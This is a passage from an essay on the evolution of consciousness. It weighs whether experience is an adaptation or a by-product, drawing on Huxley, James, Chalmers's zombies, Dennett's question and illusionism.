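| Valence is a felt quality, and feeling it is what moves the animal | An adaptation |
| Valence is always felt, but the feeling contributes nothing | A by-product, like the blueness of the imagined feathers |
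| Valence is an estimate that also happens to produce experience | A by-product |
| Valence and experience are separate, and selection favoured both for helping the animal choose | Part of one adaptation |
| Experience began as a side effect of valence and later came to help with choosing | A by-product at first, which selection then favoured for its new use |

### Huxley's whistle

The best-known image of epiphenomenalism comes from the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he compared an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work but has no influence on its machinery. He thought the same was true of people, whom he called "conscious automata". In his view, when a woman decides to stand up, something in her brain causes both the standing and the feeling of having decided.

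Huxley based his argument partly on experiments he had repeated, in which the physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the front part of a frog's brain. The frog still hopped, swam, and kept its balance on a hand that slowly tilted. Huxley concluded that a frog moves just as well without consciousness as with it. But he assumed that the operation had removed the frog's consciousness, and Merker, who locates experience in the upper brainstem, would doubt that.

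Huxley's human case was a French soldier with a head wound who had spells in which he ate, smoked and dressed as usual but did not react when stuck with pins. He was normally honest, but during the spells he stole whatever he could. If he was unconscious during them, as Huxley thought possible, the case fits poorly with the view that consciousness makes no difference, because he behaved differently. But the injury could have caused both the loss of consciousness and the stealing, so the case isn't strong evidence for either side.

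A real steam whistle is also a poor example of something without effects, because it uses steam that could have helped to turn the wheels, and its noise clears cows off the line. If experience had similar effects, natural selection could act on it.

### Awareness as a rainbow

The psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan have updated Huxley's view. In *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017), they compare awareness to a rainbow, which sunlight and raindrops produce and which has no influence on the weather. People once gave rainbows purposes, such as marking God's promise never to flood the earth again. Oakley and Halligan think that looking for the function of awareness is a similar mistake.

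Suppose a man reaches his front door and remembers he has left the oven on. Halligan and Oakley (2021) argue in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* that unconscious systems in his brain retrieve the memory, select it as important and add it to a "personal narrative", a running account of what he is perceiving, thinking and doing. His brain can store this account and put parts of it into words. He calls to his wife, and she turns the oven off. In their view, the benefit comes from sharing the narrative, and the man's awareness of it does nothing for him or his wife.

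They support this with cases in which the brain does complicated work without awareness. By one estimate, a minute of speech involves 10,000 to 15,000 separate nerve and muscle events, while speakers are aware of little more than the words they say. They also cite blindsight and Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s, in which people moved a hand whenever they liked. Brain activity preparing the movement began roughly half a second before it, but people reported intending to move only about a fifth of a second before it. The same preparatory activity precedes movements that people make under hypnosis without feeling that they intend them.

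These findings show that a good deal happens in the brain before awareness, but they don't show that awareness has no effects. Every event in the brain has earlier causes, and it can still have effects of its own. People in Libet's experiments reported that their intention to move came before the movement, and Libet thought they had time to cancel it. They were also moving their hands for no reason, which is very different from deciding whether to leave a job.

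On his blog Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne asked why any of this unconscious activity should become conscious if awareness does nothing. Oakley and Halligan say they do not aim to explain why people have subjective experience at all, so they have no answer to his question.

Halligan and Oakley's model has a more serious problem explaining what people say about their feelings. If the man tells his wife that he feels sick with worry, then under the model his words come from his personal narrative, which awareness does not influence, so he would have said the same thing if he had felt nothing. Halligan and Oakley would also have described awareness in the same way if they had none.

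Their position has also shifted. In 2017 they wrote that awareness is not a product of natural selection. A later article in Interalia Magazine, *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness*, describes awareness as having evolved to help people share ideas and feelings, but still denies that it has any causal influence. These last two claims conflict if "evolved to" means that selection favoured awareness for this effect, because something without effects cannot help people share anything. In their model, selection could instead favour the narrative and the ability to communicate it.

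### Why do burns hurt?

William James drafted a defence of the automaton theory but never published it, and he later became the theory's best-known opponent. Besedin (2016) notes in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?* that some believe James's main objection originated in a book Herbert Spencer published in 1870, before Huxley's lecture. James is usually credited with the first classic statement of this objection, in 1879, and George Romanes may have reached it independently in 1882.

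James pointed out that the things that harm people mostly hurt and the things that keep them alive mostly please. If feelings did nothing, he saw no reason why burns should not be delightful and breathing an agony. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Harmful events are usually unpleasant, and beneficial ones are usually pleasant.
2. This match is too regular to be a coincidence.
3. The best explanation is natural selection. Animals that enjoyed suffocating would have died young.
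4. Selection can match feelings to events in this way only if feelings affect what animals do.
5. So feelings affect what animals do.

The match between pleasure and benefit, and between pain and harm, has exceptions. James thought these involved experiences that were not vital or not universal. Drunkenness is harmful and pleasant, but most of our ancestors had little opportunity to get drunk. He quoted the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would either hate it or be able to drink it safely. Childbirth is harder to explain this way because it is painful despite being both vital and common.

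In support of the third premise, Klein, in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, identifies three features of these pleasures and pains that James took as signs of selection: the pattern is innate, systematically linked to what happens in the brain, and the same in everyone. If people had learned to dislike burns, upbringing could explain the match instead.

James listed about nine kinds of harm, including suffocation, thirst, wounds and poison. If each could just as easily have felt pleasant, the chance that all nine would feel unpleasant by coincidence is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512.

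The epiphenomenalist can reply that the nine are not independent. Selection gave animals brains that respond to all sorts of damage in a similar way, by stopping what they are doing and getting away. If a law of nature links that kind of brain activity to unpleasantness, every harm that sets it off will hurt. The only remaining coincidence is that the law links avoidance to unpleasant feelings rather than pleasant ones, and on the same crude reckoning, the chance of that is 1 in 2.

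A defender of James will say that even one lucky law needs explaining, but someone who believes that feelings have effects needs a law too. If it is a brute fact that pain causes avoidance, the world might instead have contained pains that animals pursued, and selection would then have matched pain to food. The law that pain causes avoidance is therefore also lucky, since under the alternative animals would be in agony whenever things went well.

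For this reason, Mørch goes further in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*. She thinks the argument supports the view that feelings have their effects because of how they feel. On this view, pain makes a creature try to avoid it because it is painful, so no pain could by its nature attract. The match between how feelings feel and what they do would then not be luck, but many scientists would be reluctant to accept that feelings have powers of their own.

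Most physicalists, who think that everything about the mind is physical, would say that pain is a certain process in the brain. That process makes animals pull away from fire, so pain makes them pull away from fire, and selection for the process was selection for pain. Physicalists can therefore accept James's conclusion without supposing that feelings add anything to the physics. Some define pain as whatever state has this effect, so on their view a burn could not feel delightful and still cause the usual avoidance. Others still have to explain why this particular process feels bad.

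William Robinson (not the Robinson who wrote about spandrels) is an epiphenomenalist, but in *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014) he calls James's argument "formidable", though he thinks there are ways to attack it. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Someone who had always seen green where others see red would pick ripe strawberries just as well, so a match between harm and pain is no evidence of what the look of red does.

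### Complex, costly and widespread

Biologists often infer that a trait is an adaptation when it is complicated and common and uses a lot of resources, even if they don't know what it does. Complicated traits rarely arise by chance, and selection tends to remove useless traits that take a lot of resources. For example, the blind cave fish of Mexico lost their eyes in the dark, and eyes and the brain tissue that processes vision use a lot of energy.

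Mikhalevich accepts this reasoning in general but thinks the evidence needed to apply it to consciousness is missing. Measurements of the brain's energy use have not isolated any energy used by experience itself. It is also unclear whether experience is complex in the biologist's sense. She suggests that people may mistake the high value they place on their inner lives for a sign of complexity.

Lacalli tries to supply the missing evidence of complexity. He grants that one or a few lucky mutations might have turned an unconscious pathway into a conscious one. But experience has many different contents, such as pain, sweetness and the look of blue, and he thinks there is almost no chance that they all arose by luck. He concludes that selection must have made them distinct over many generations, so each must have been useful.

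However, if experience accompanies brain processes, it could inherit its variety from them, as the shadow of a hand has five fingers because the hand does. Selection would have favored different brain responses to injury and to sugar whether or not the animal felt either. Lacalli's argument works only if the contents of experience could have stayed the same while the brain processes behind them changed.

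Even if consciousness is widespread, that would be weak evidence that it has a function. Researchers disagree about how widespread it is, and by-products can be very common, such as the nipples of most male mammals and the red color of blood in nearly all vertebrates.

### Evidence for a by-product

The strongest evidence that experience is a by-product would be an explanation of why some brain process, favoured by selection for another reason, always brings experience with it. The redness of blood has an explanation of this kind. Haemoglobin is red because of the way it absorbs light, so a chemist can predict that any animal with enough of it in its blood will have red blood. Mikhalevich wonders whether by-product explanations depend too much on quirks of history to predict where else consciousness will occur. The haemoglobin example suggests that they need not, if the link is physical or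 chemical. A quirk of development is a less reliable basis for prediction. Men have nipples, for example, but male mice do not, because hormones destroy the tissue before nipples form.

Experiments could also test whether people do a task equally well with and without consciousness of the stimulus. If they did, over a wide range of tasks and with equally strong signals, consciousness would be more likely to be a by-product. So far, the results on learning from reward suggest the opposite, although weaker signals in the unconscious condition might explain them.

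The two kinds of explanation also predict different patterns among species. If experience is an adaptation for choosing among competing needs, it should fade in lineages that no longer face such choices, as eyes did in many cave animals. If it is a by-product of valence, it should persist for as long as valence does, however simple the animal's life becomes. Sea squirts are a poor test because their larvae break down most of their nervous system after settling on a rock, including the machinery for valence. A better test would be a species that still needs to tell good from bad but has few choices to make, such as a parasite that spends its life inside one host, though biologists would need a way to tell whether it feels anything.

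## Would any of these hypotheses explain experience itself?

Suppose biologists proved that experience is an adaptation that spread because animals that felt thirst and cold left more offspring than rivals that only detected them. Many philosophers think this would still not explain why detecting cold feels like anything, and some think no discovery about function could.

### The question that stays open

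A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so biologists explained the gene when they worked out how DNA does this. Anyone who accepted their account but still asked why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) argued that someone can accept a complete account of how the brain tells colours apart, remembers them and names them, and still sensibly ask why experience accompanies any of this. He called this question the hard problem. The "easy" problems are to explain abilities such as attention, the reporting of mental states and the deliberate control of behaviour, though he thought even these would probably take a century or two to solve. He complained that many authors begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of something easier, such as report.

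His point also applies to hypotheses about why consciousness evolved. A function is defined by what it does, and we can always ask why doing that feels like something. So naming the function of consciousness does not explain the feeling. Baars's global workspace, for example, may explain how people can reason and talk about what they see, but it leaves open why they experience information that is widely available in the brain.

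This argument concerns explanation, and Chalmers allows that experience may turn out to have an important function. Jerry Fodor was more doubtful. Reviewing Dan Lloyd's philosophical novel *Radiant Cool* in the London Review of Books in 2004, he wrote that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed", a remark Humphrey quotes. Fodor argued that very complicated mental processes can be unconscious, and that nobody could name one that the mind performs only because it is conscious. Skora's experiments suggest that learning which action brings a reward may be one such process, though Fodor could have replied that masking a stimulus also weakens its signal.

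Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, argue that any intelligent activity people perform consciously could in principle go on without consciousness. Lust, for example, gives people a strong incentive to have sex. But a male luna moth flies miles toward a female's scent, and an unfelt chemical sensor could guide him just as well as an arousing smell. Flanagan and Polger suspect that consciousness helps people learn, but they cannot find a good reason why evolution produced creatures that learn this way instead of equally clever ones that feel nothing.

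### Why should a teaching signal hurt?

The claim that pain teaches animals to avoid harm is among the most plausible of these hypotheses, so it is a good example for examining the gap between explaining what consciousness does and explaining experience itself.

An explanation can show why a damage signal helps an animal survive without showing why the signal should hurt. Suppose a rat's brain stores a value for each place, starting at 0, and a burn produces a signal of −10. Each burn moves the stored value halfway toward the signal, so the value is −5 after one burn and −7.5 after two. If the rat avoids any place with a value below −4, one burn is enough to keep it off a hot plate, which explains why rats with the signal outlive rats without it. This also explains why the signal should be strong, since a signal of −6 would leave the value at −3 after the first burn, and the rat would have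 to burn itself again before it avoided the plate.

In *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker*, Harnad (2000) challenges anyone who thinks consciousness has survival value to describe the mechanism that provides the benefit, then explain how the animal would lose the benefit if exactly the same mechanism worked unconsciously. An animal with an injured leg has to detect the damage, rest the leg and avoid whatever injured it, and Harnad sees no reason why it could not do all three without feeling anything. Natural selection can favour an animal for avoiding injury whether or not the injury hurts. Harnad suspects that people keep looking for a survival value because they feel that they act by conscious choice.

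His challenge is unfair to some of the hypotheses because it assumes that the feeling could be removed without changing the mechanism. If pain is part of the mechanism, that is like removing a knife's sharpness without changing its edge. The challenge works best against people who think of feeling as something added to the mechanism.

Better measurements would not explain experience either. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagines an "experience meter" that detects whether a system is conscious. With one, biologists could find out whether bees feel anything and how many times experience evolved. They might discover that every animal with a certain teaching signal feels pain and that no other animal does. They still would not know why the signal and the pain go together.

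Harnad made the same criticism of the theme issue that Fitch, Allen and Roskies edited. In *Pondering "Consciousness"*, a commentary he wrote with ChatGPT, he separates the problem of finding out which animals feel from that of explaining why they feel. He says that nearly all the contributors take feeling for granted and then describe what it does. Moncoucy and colleagues, for example, explain how pleasure motivates an animal but not why the motivating signal is pleasant. Andrews and Miller assume that comfort in company must be felt if it is to hold a group together.

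Harnad's criticism applies to most of the papers, but it is less fair to Klein and Barron, who say openly that they assume the link between brain activity and experience.

### Zombies and natural selection

Philosophers illustrate the gap with zombies, imagined creatures that are physically identical to conscious people and behave identically but have no experience. A zombie that touches a hot stove says "ouch" but feels no pain.

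Chalmers argues that the idea of a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience, contains no contradiction, so a world physically identical to ours but without experience is possible. He concludes that the physical facts leave out something about our world, and that materialism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts, is false. He borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God fixes all the physical facts and then still has to decide whether anyone will be conscious. Chalmers doesn't think zombies exist in our world, where he thinks an exact copy of his body would be as conscious as he is.

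Chalmers argues that natural selection cannot explain why conscious people evolved instead of zombies, because his zombie twin would leave just as many copies of his genes. He also argues that whatever principles connect brains with experience do not depend on evolution. A copy of him that had popped into existence a million years ago would have been conscious too. On his view, evolution explains why such brains came to exist, but the principles that make them conscious already held before there were any brains.

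The conclusion that there is an explanatory gap is more secure than the conclusion that materialism is false, because it doesn't depend on zombies being possible. Critics of the argument against materialism point out that people can imagine impossible things. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, can imagine water that contains no hydrogen. Chalmers replies that what people can coherently imagine is the right test of an explanation. If someone who understands a brain process completely can still imagine it happening without any feeling, the description of the process hasn't explained the feeling. This is a good defence of the explanatory gap, but refuting materialism also requires zombies to be possible.

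In *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an article on the website IAI, the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup argues that materialists cannot give experience a function. Under materialism, he says, physical things consist entirely of quantities such as mass and charge, and only quantities have effects. But experience consists of qualities. Telling Helen Keller, who was blind, that red light oscillates about 430 trillion times a second would not have told her what red looks like. He concludes that if materialism is true, experience has no effects, so natural selection could not have favoured it.

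Even if this were right, experience could have evolved as a by-product. The argument also relies on a premise that materialists reject, that experience is something more than the processes physicists measure. Keller could not have learned what red looks like from a number, but the experience of red could still be physical, because reading about a physical process, such as digestion, need not make it happen in the reader.

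Kastrup's argument does pose a problem for anyone who accepts that physical causes explain all behaviour but believes that experience is non-physical. Chalmers comes close to this position. He thinks basic laws of nature connect experience to physical processes, and that the physical world leaves no room for a "ghost in the machine" to do extra work. On this view, pain seems to do nothing, which again raises James's question about why burns hurt.

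A biological reply to the zombie twin is that natural selection chooses among variants that arise, so a zombie matters to evolution only if ancestral animals could have had zombie rivals. Quillette's *The Claude Delusion* (2026), a response to the biologist Richard Dawkins, argues that they could not. It claims that unconscious computation requires symbols and rules, which could not exist before animals had language. That reason is weak, because nervous systems do a great deal of unconscious work without language, as the withdrawal reflex shows. Even so, if every mutation that produced flexible learning in early animals also produced feeling, unfeeling learners never existed to compete with feeling ones.

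### If feeling does something

Fitch and colleagues think that looking for the function of consciousness undermines the zombie argument. If an animal needs the painfulness of pain to learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, an animal without it would go back and hurt itself again. It would behave differently from a conscious animal, so it would not be a zombie. The same argument applies to any function that only experience can perform.

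The reasoning is valid, but how much it proves depends on the kind of zombie. In a world with our laws of nature, it rules out creatures that behave exactly like conscious animals but lack experience. Chalmers's zombie has every cell and connection that a person has, including whatever makes people avoid hot stoves, and he already agrees that our laws of nature rule it out. To show that it would go back to the stove, Fitch and colleagues would have to say either that experience is a physical process in the brain, so a physical copy cannot lack it, or that experience is non-physical and affects nerve cells. Most biologists would choose the first. But then the argument against zombies depends on the claim that experience is physical, which Chalmers disputes.

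Experiments would not resolve this problem. If animals stopped learning whenever their pain disappeared, someone who believes zombies are possible could attribute the change to the loss of the brain process that accompanies pain.

Fitch and colleagues concede that their question could be seen as assuming an answer to the one that zombies raise. They reply that accepting the zombie argument means giving up too early. A few centuries ago, people thought that no material process could explain life and that living things must contain a vital spark. Biologists then explained growth, metabolism and reproduction without it. Fitch and colleagues are willing to bet that consciousness will also turn out to have a material explanation.

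Chalmers had already answered this comparison. People believed in a vital spark because they doubted that matter alone could do things like reproduce and adapt, and they lost that reason once biologists showed how it does. But people know about pain because they feel it, not because it would explain some behaviour, so explaining the behaviour leaves the pain still to be explained.

His reply shows that the two cases differ in an important way, but not that consciousness will stay unexplained. Research on life changed what people meant by "life", and research on the brain could also change what people mean by "experience". A working biologist can accept the bet and get on with experiments in the meantime, but has to admit that nobody can yet say what the explanation would look like.

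### One process or two?

Identity theorists hold that experiences are brain processes. Flanagan and Polger note that anyone who accepts this will deny that two brains could be in exactly the same state with only one conscious. If pain is the process that keeps the rat off the hot plate, then pain has a function in the ordinary biological sense, as in the physicalist answer to James.

*Function and Phenomenology* defends a version of this view, in which experience is identical to certain functions that control behaviour. It objects that when Chalmers asks why experience "accompanies" these functions, he already assumes that the two are distinct. Nobody has to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens, because they were the same man. *The Evolutionary Function of Consciousness and Fregean Representationalism* (Turzynski, 2017) makes the related proposal that experience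 is a necessary part of how the mind's other functions work and so can benefit an animal.

The main weakness of the identity theory is that people have to accept the identity without seeing why it holds. A chemist can work out from how water molecules attract one another that water will be liquid at room temperature, but nobody can work out from a description of nerve cells that their activity will hurt instead of itch. Identity theorists can answer that feeling a pain and studying it in a scanner are two ways of knowing one thing, so it's no surprise if neither can be derived from the other. But a perfect match between pain and a brain process would fit Chalmers's basic laws as well as it fits the identity theory. The best reason to prefer identity is that it is simpler and allows pain to have effects.

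Identity theorists also have to say which process they think pain is. If it is a particular kind of activity in mammalian nerve cells, crows and octopuses may feel no pain, however well they learn. Flanagan and Polger call such a requirement chauvinistic, since surgeons can already replace hearts, and a different sort of brain might likewise do the same work as ours. If pain is instead any process that does a certain job, anything with such a process feels pain, however it is built. Supporters of integrated information theory reject this because they think two networks can behave identically while only one is conscious.

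Some researchers think they can avoid these difficulties by starting with feelings. Chalmers wrote that, for any mental function, we cannot know in advance that explaining it will also explain experience. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) suggests that the function of feeling is an exception, because a feeling has to be felt, whereas vision might happen without experience, as it seems to in blindsight.

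That is true, but it only moves the gap. An account of feeling, so defined, would explain experience, but nobody can tell whether an account of the rat's teaching signal is an account of feeling. The paper accepts that some valuations may be unconscious, and that one of its arguments shows only that such a state, if conscious, is limited in how it can feel.

### "Then what happens?"

In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) called the hard problem a chimera that distracts researchers from a better question: once something becomes conscious, "then what happens?" Fitch and colleagues propose calling this Dennett's question.

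A cook who burns a hand swears, runs the tap, tells a colleague that the hob is still on, and remembers the burn the next morning. Researchers can ask whether each of these would have happened if the damage signal had never become conscious. The question is useful to evolutionary biologists because natural selection can act on consciousness only through its effects.

One effect of the pain is that the cook, if asked, may insist that it has a quality no brain scan could capture. Dennett thought that a complete answer to the question would explain this conviction along with the other effects, and that the hard problem would then dissolve. He also doubted that anyone can really imagine a zombie. *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995) argues that philosophers who think they have done so underestimate how much they would have to imagine. A zombie would have to worry about its hand,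 dread the next burn and lie awake thinking about it, insofar as these are things brains do. As people include more of this, it becomes less clear what the zombie is supposed to lack.

Chalmers objects that Dennett sometimes simply assumes that once the functions are explained, nothing is left. People who use Dennett's question only to guide research can ignore this dispute, as Fitch and colleagues do when they say that both his question and the question of what experience is like need answers. People who accept Dennett's whole view have to believe that once the swearing, the memory and the conviction are explained, nothing about the pain remains to be explained, which many find impossible to believe when they are in pain.

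### Explaining the belief instead

Zombies also raise the question of why people believe in the hard problem. The philosopher Todd Moody argued that a planet of zombies who had never met conscious creatures would not invent words for experience. Flanagan and Polger disagree, arguing that zombies would notice that their neighbours walk into trees when their eyes point the wrong way, and might call pointing one's eyes the right way "seeing". If the speech centres of their brains stayed active at night, they might describe this activity in the morning and call it a "dream". They could then wonder whether other zombies "see" and "dream" as they do, and whether some of them might be zombies.

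If that is right, researchers could explain people's talk of an inexplicable feeling without mentioning the feeling itself. Illusionists conclude that only the belief in such a feeling needs explaining.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the version of illusionism that the philosopher Keith Frankish set out in 2016. Illusionists accept that people have pains, perceptions and thoughts, but deny that these have a further private quality that functional and physical explanations must leave out. They think that when people attend to their own states, their brains misrepresent those states as having such a quality. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* also looks for the source of the puzzle in how people think.

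Illusionism would make the evolutionary question easier to answer, because biologists would only have to explain why natural selection produced brains that represent damage to the body as awful and indescribable. A plausible answer is that a rat deciding where to step benefits from a simple, urgent signal that it can't reason away, and has no use for an accurate list of which nerve cells are firing. Humphrey's account is partly similar, in that he thinks the brain represents sensations as having strange properties and that this makes an animal matter to itself. But he rejects the word "illusion" because the animal is not misinformed about what is happening to it.

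Critics object that seeming to be in pain is already an experience, so the illusion contains what it is supposed to explain away. Illusionists can answer that something can misrepresent without feeling anything, as a stopped clock does. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means denying that pain has a felt quality, which most people are more certain of than any theory of the brain. Illusionists also have to explain why agony is so bad if it has no such quality. They can say that pain matters because of what it does to a person, including the distress and the desperate wish for it to stop, but critics will reply that a zombie would have all of that too.

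### Why it spread and how it is possible

An evolutionary explanation always relies on facts that evolution did not create. Natural selection explains why skeletons contain calcium phosphate, but it relies on the mineral already being hard, which chemistry explains. Similarly, an evolutionary account of pain can explain why animals came to have certain brain processes, but another theory would have to explain why those processes hurt.

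*Scaling up from sentience* similarly separates how any experience can exist from how evolution realised it in brains. Lacalli adds two questions more directly about evolution.

| Question | Applied to pain | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | How can any physical process hurt? | An identity, a basic law of nature, or a good argument that nothing further needs explaining |
| Realisation | Which process in an animal's brain produces pain? | Research on brains, such as studies of people who can locate an injury but do not mind it |
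| Advantage | Why would animals that felt pain do better than animals with an unfelt signal? | Tasks that animals perform worse when the signal reaches the brain without being felt |
| Effect | Does the painfulness itself change what an animal does? | Partly experiments, and partly the answer about existence |

Lacalli thinks that no theory has yet dealt adequately with existence or realisation. Klein and Barron's comparison with Morgan suggests that researchers can still make progress on advantage. Later biologists worked out the chemistry that Morgan lacked.

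But chemistry could explain genes because a gene is defined by what it does. Chalmers argues that experience is not defined that way, so the comparison with genes is a better reason to continue the evolutionary work than to expect that work to explain experience.

Whether phenomenal experience exists also affects what a successful evolutionary hypothesis would explain. As with Klein and Barron's interface, pain would be an adaptation if it is the brain process that selection favoured, and a by-product if it is a further effect that does nothing. If illusionists are right, the hypothesis would explain pain itself, though researchers would still need to explain why people think pain has a quality that science cannot explain.
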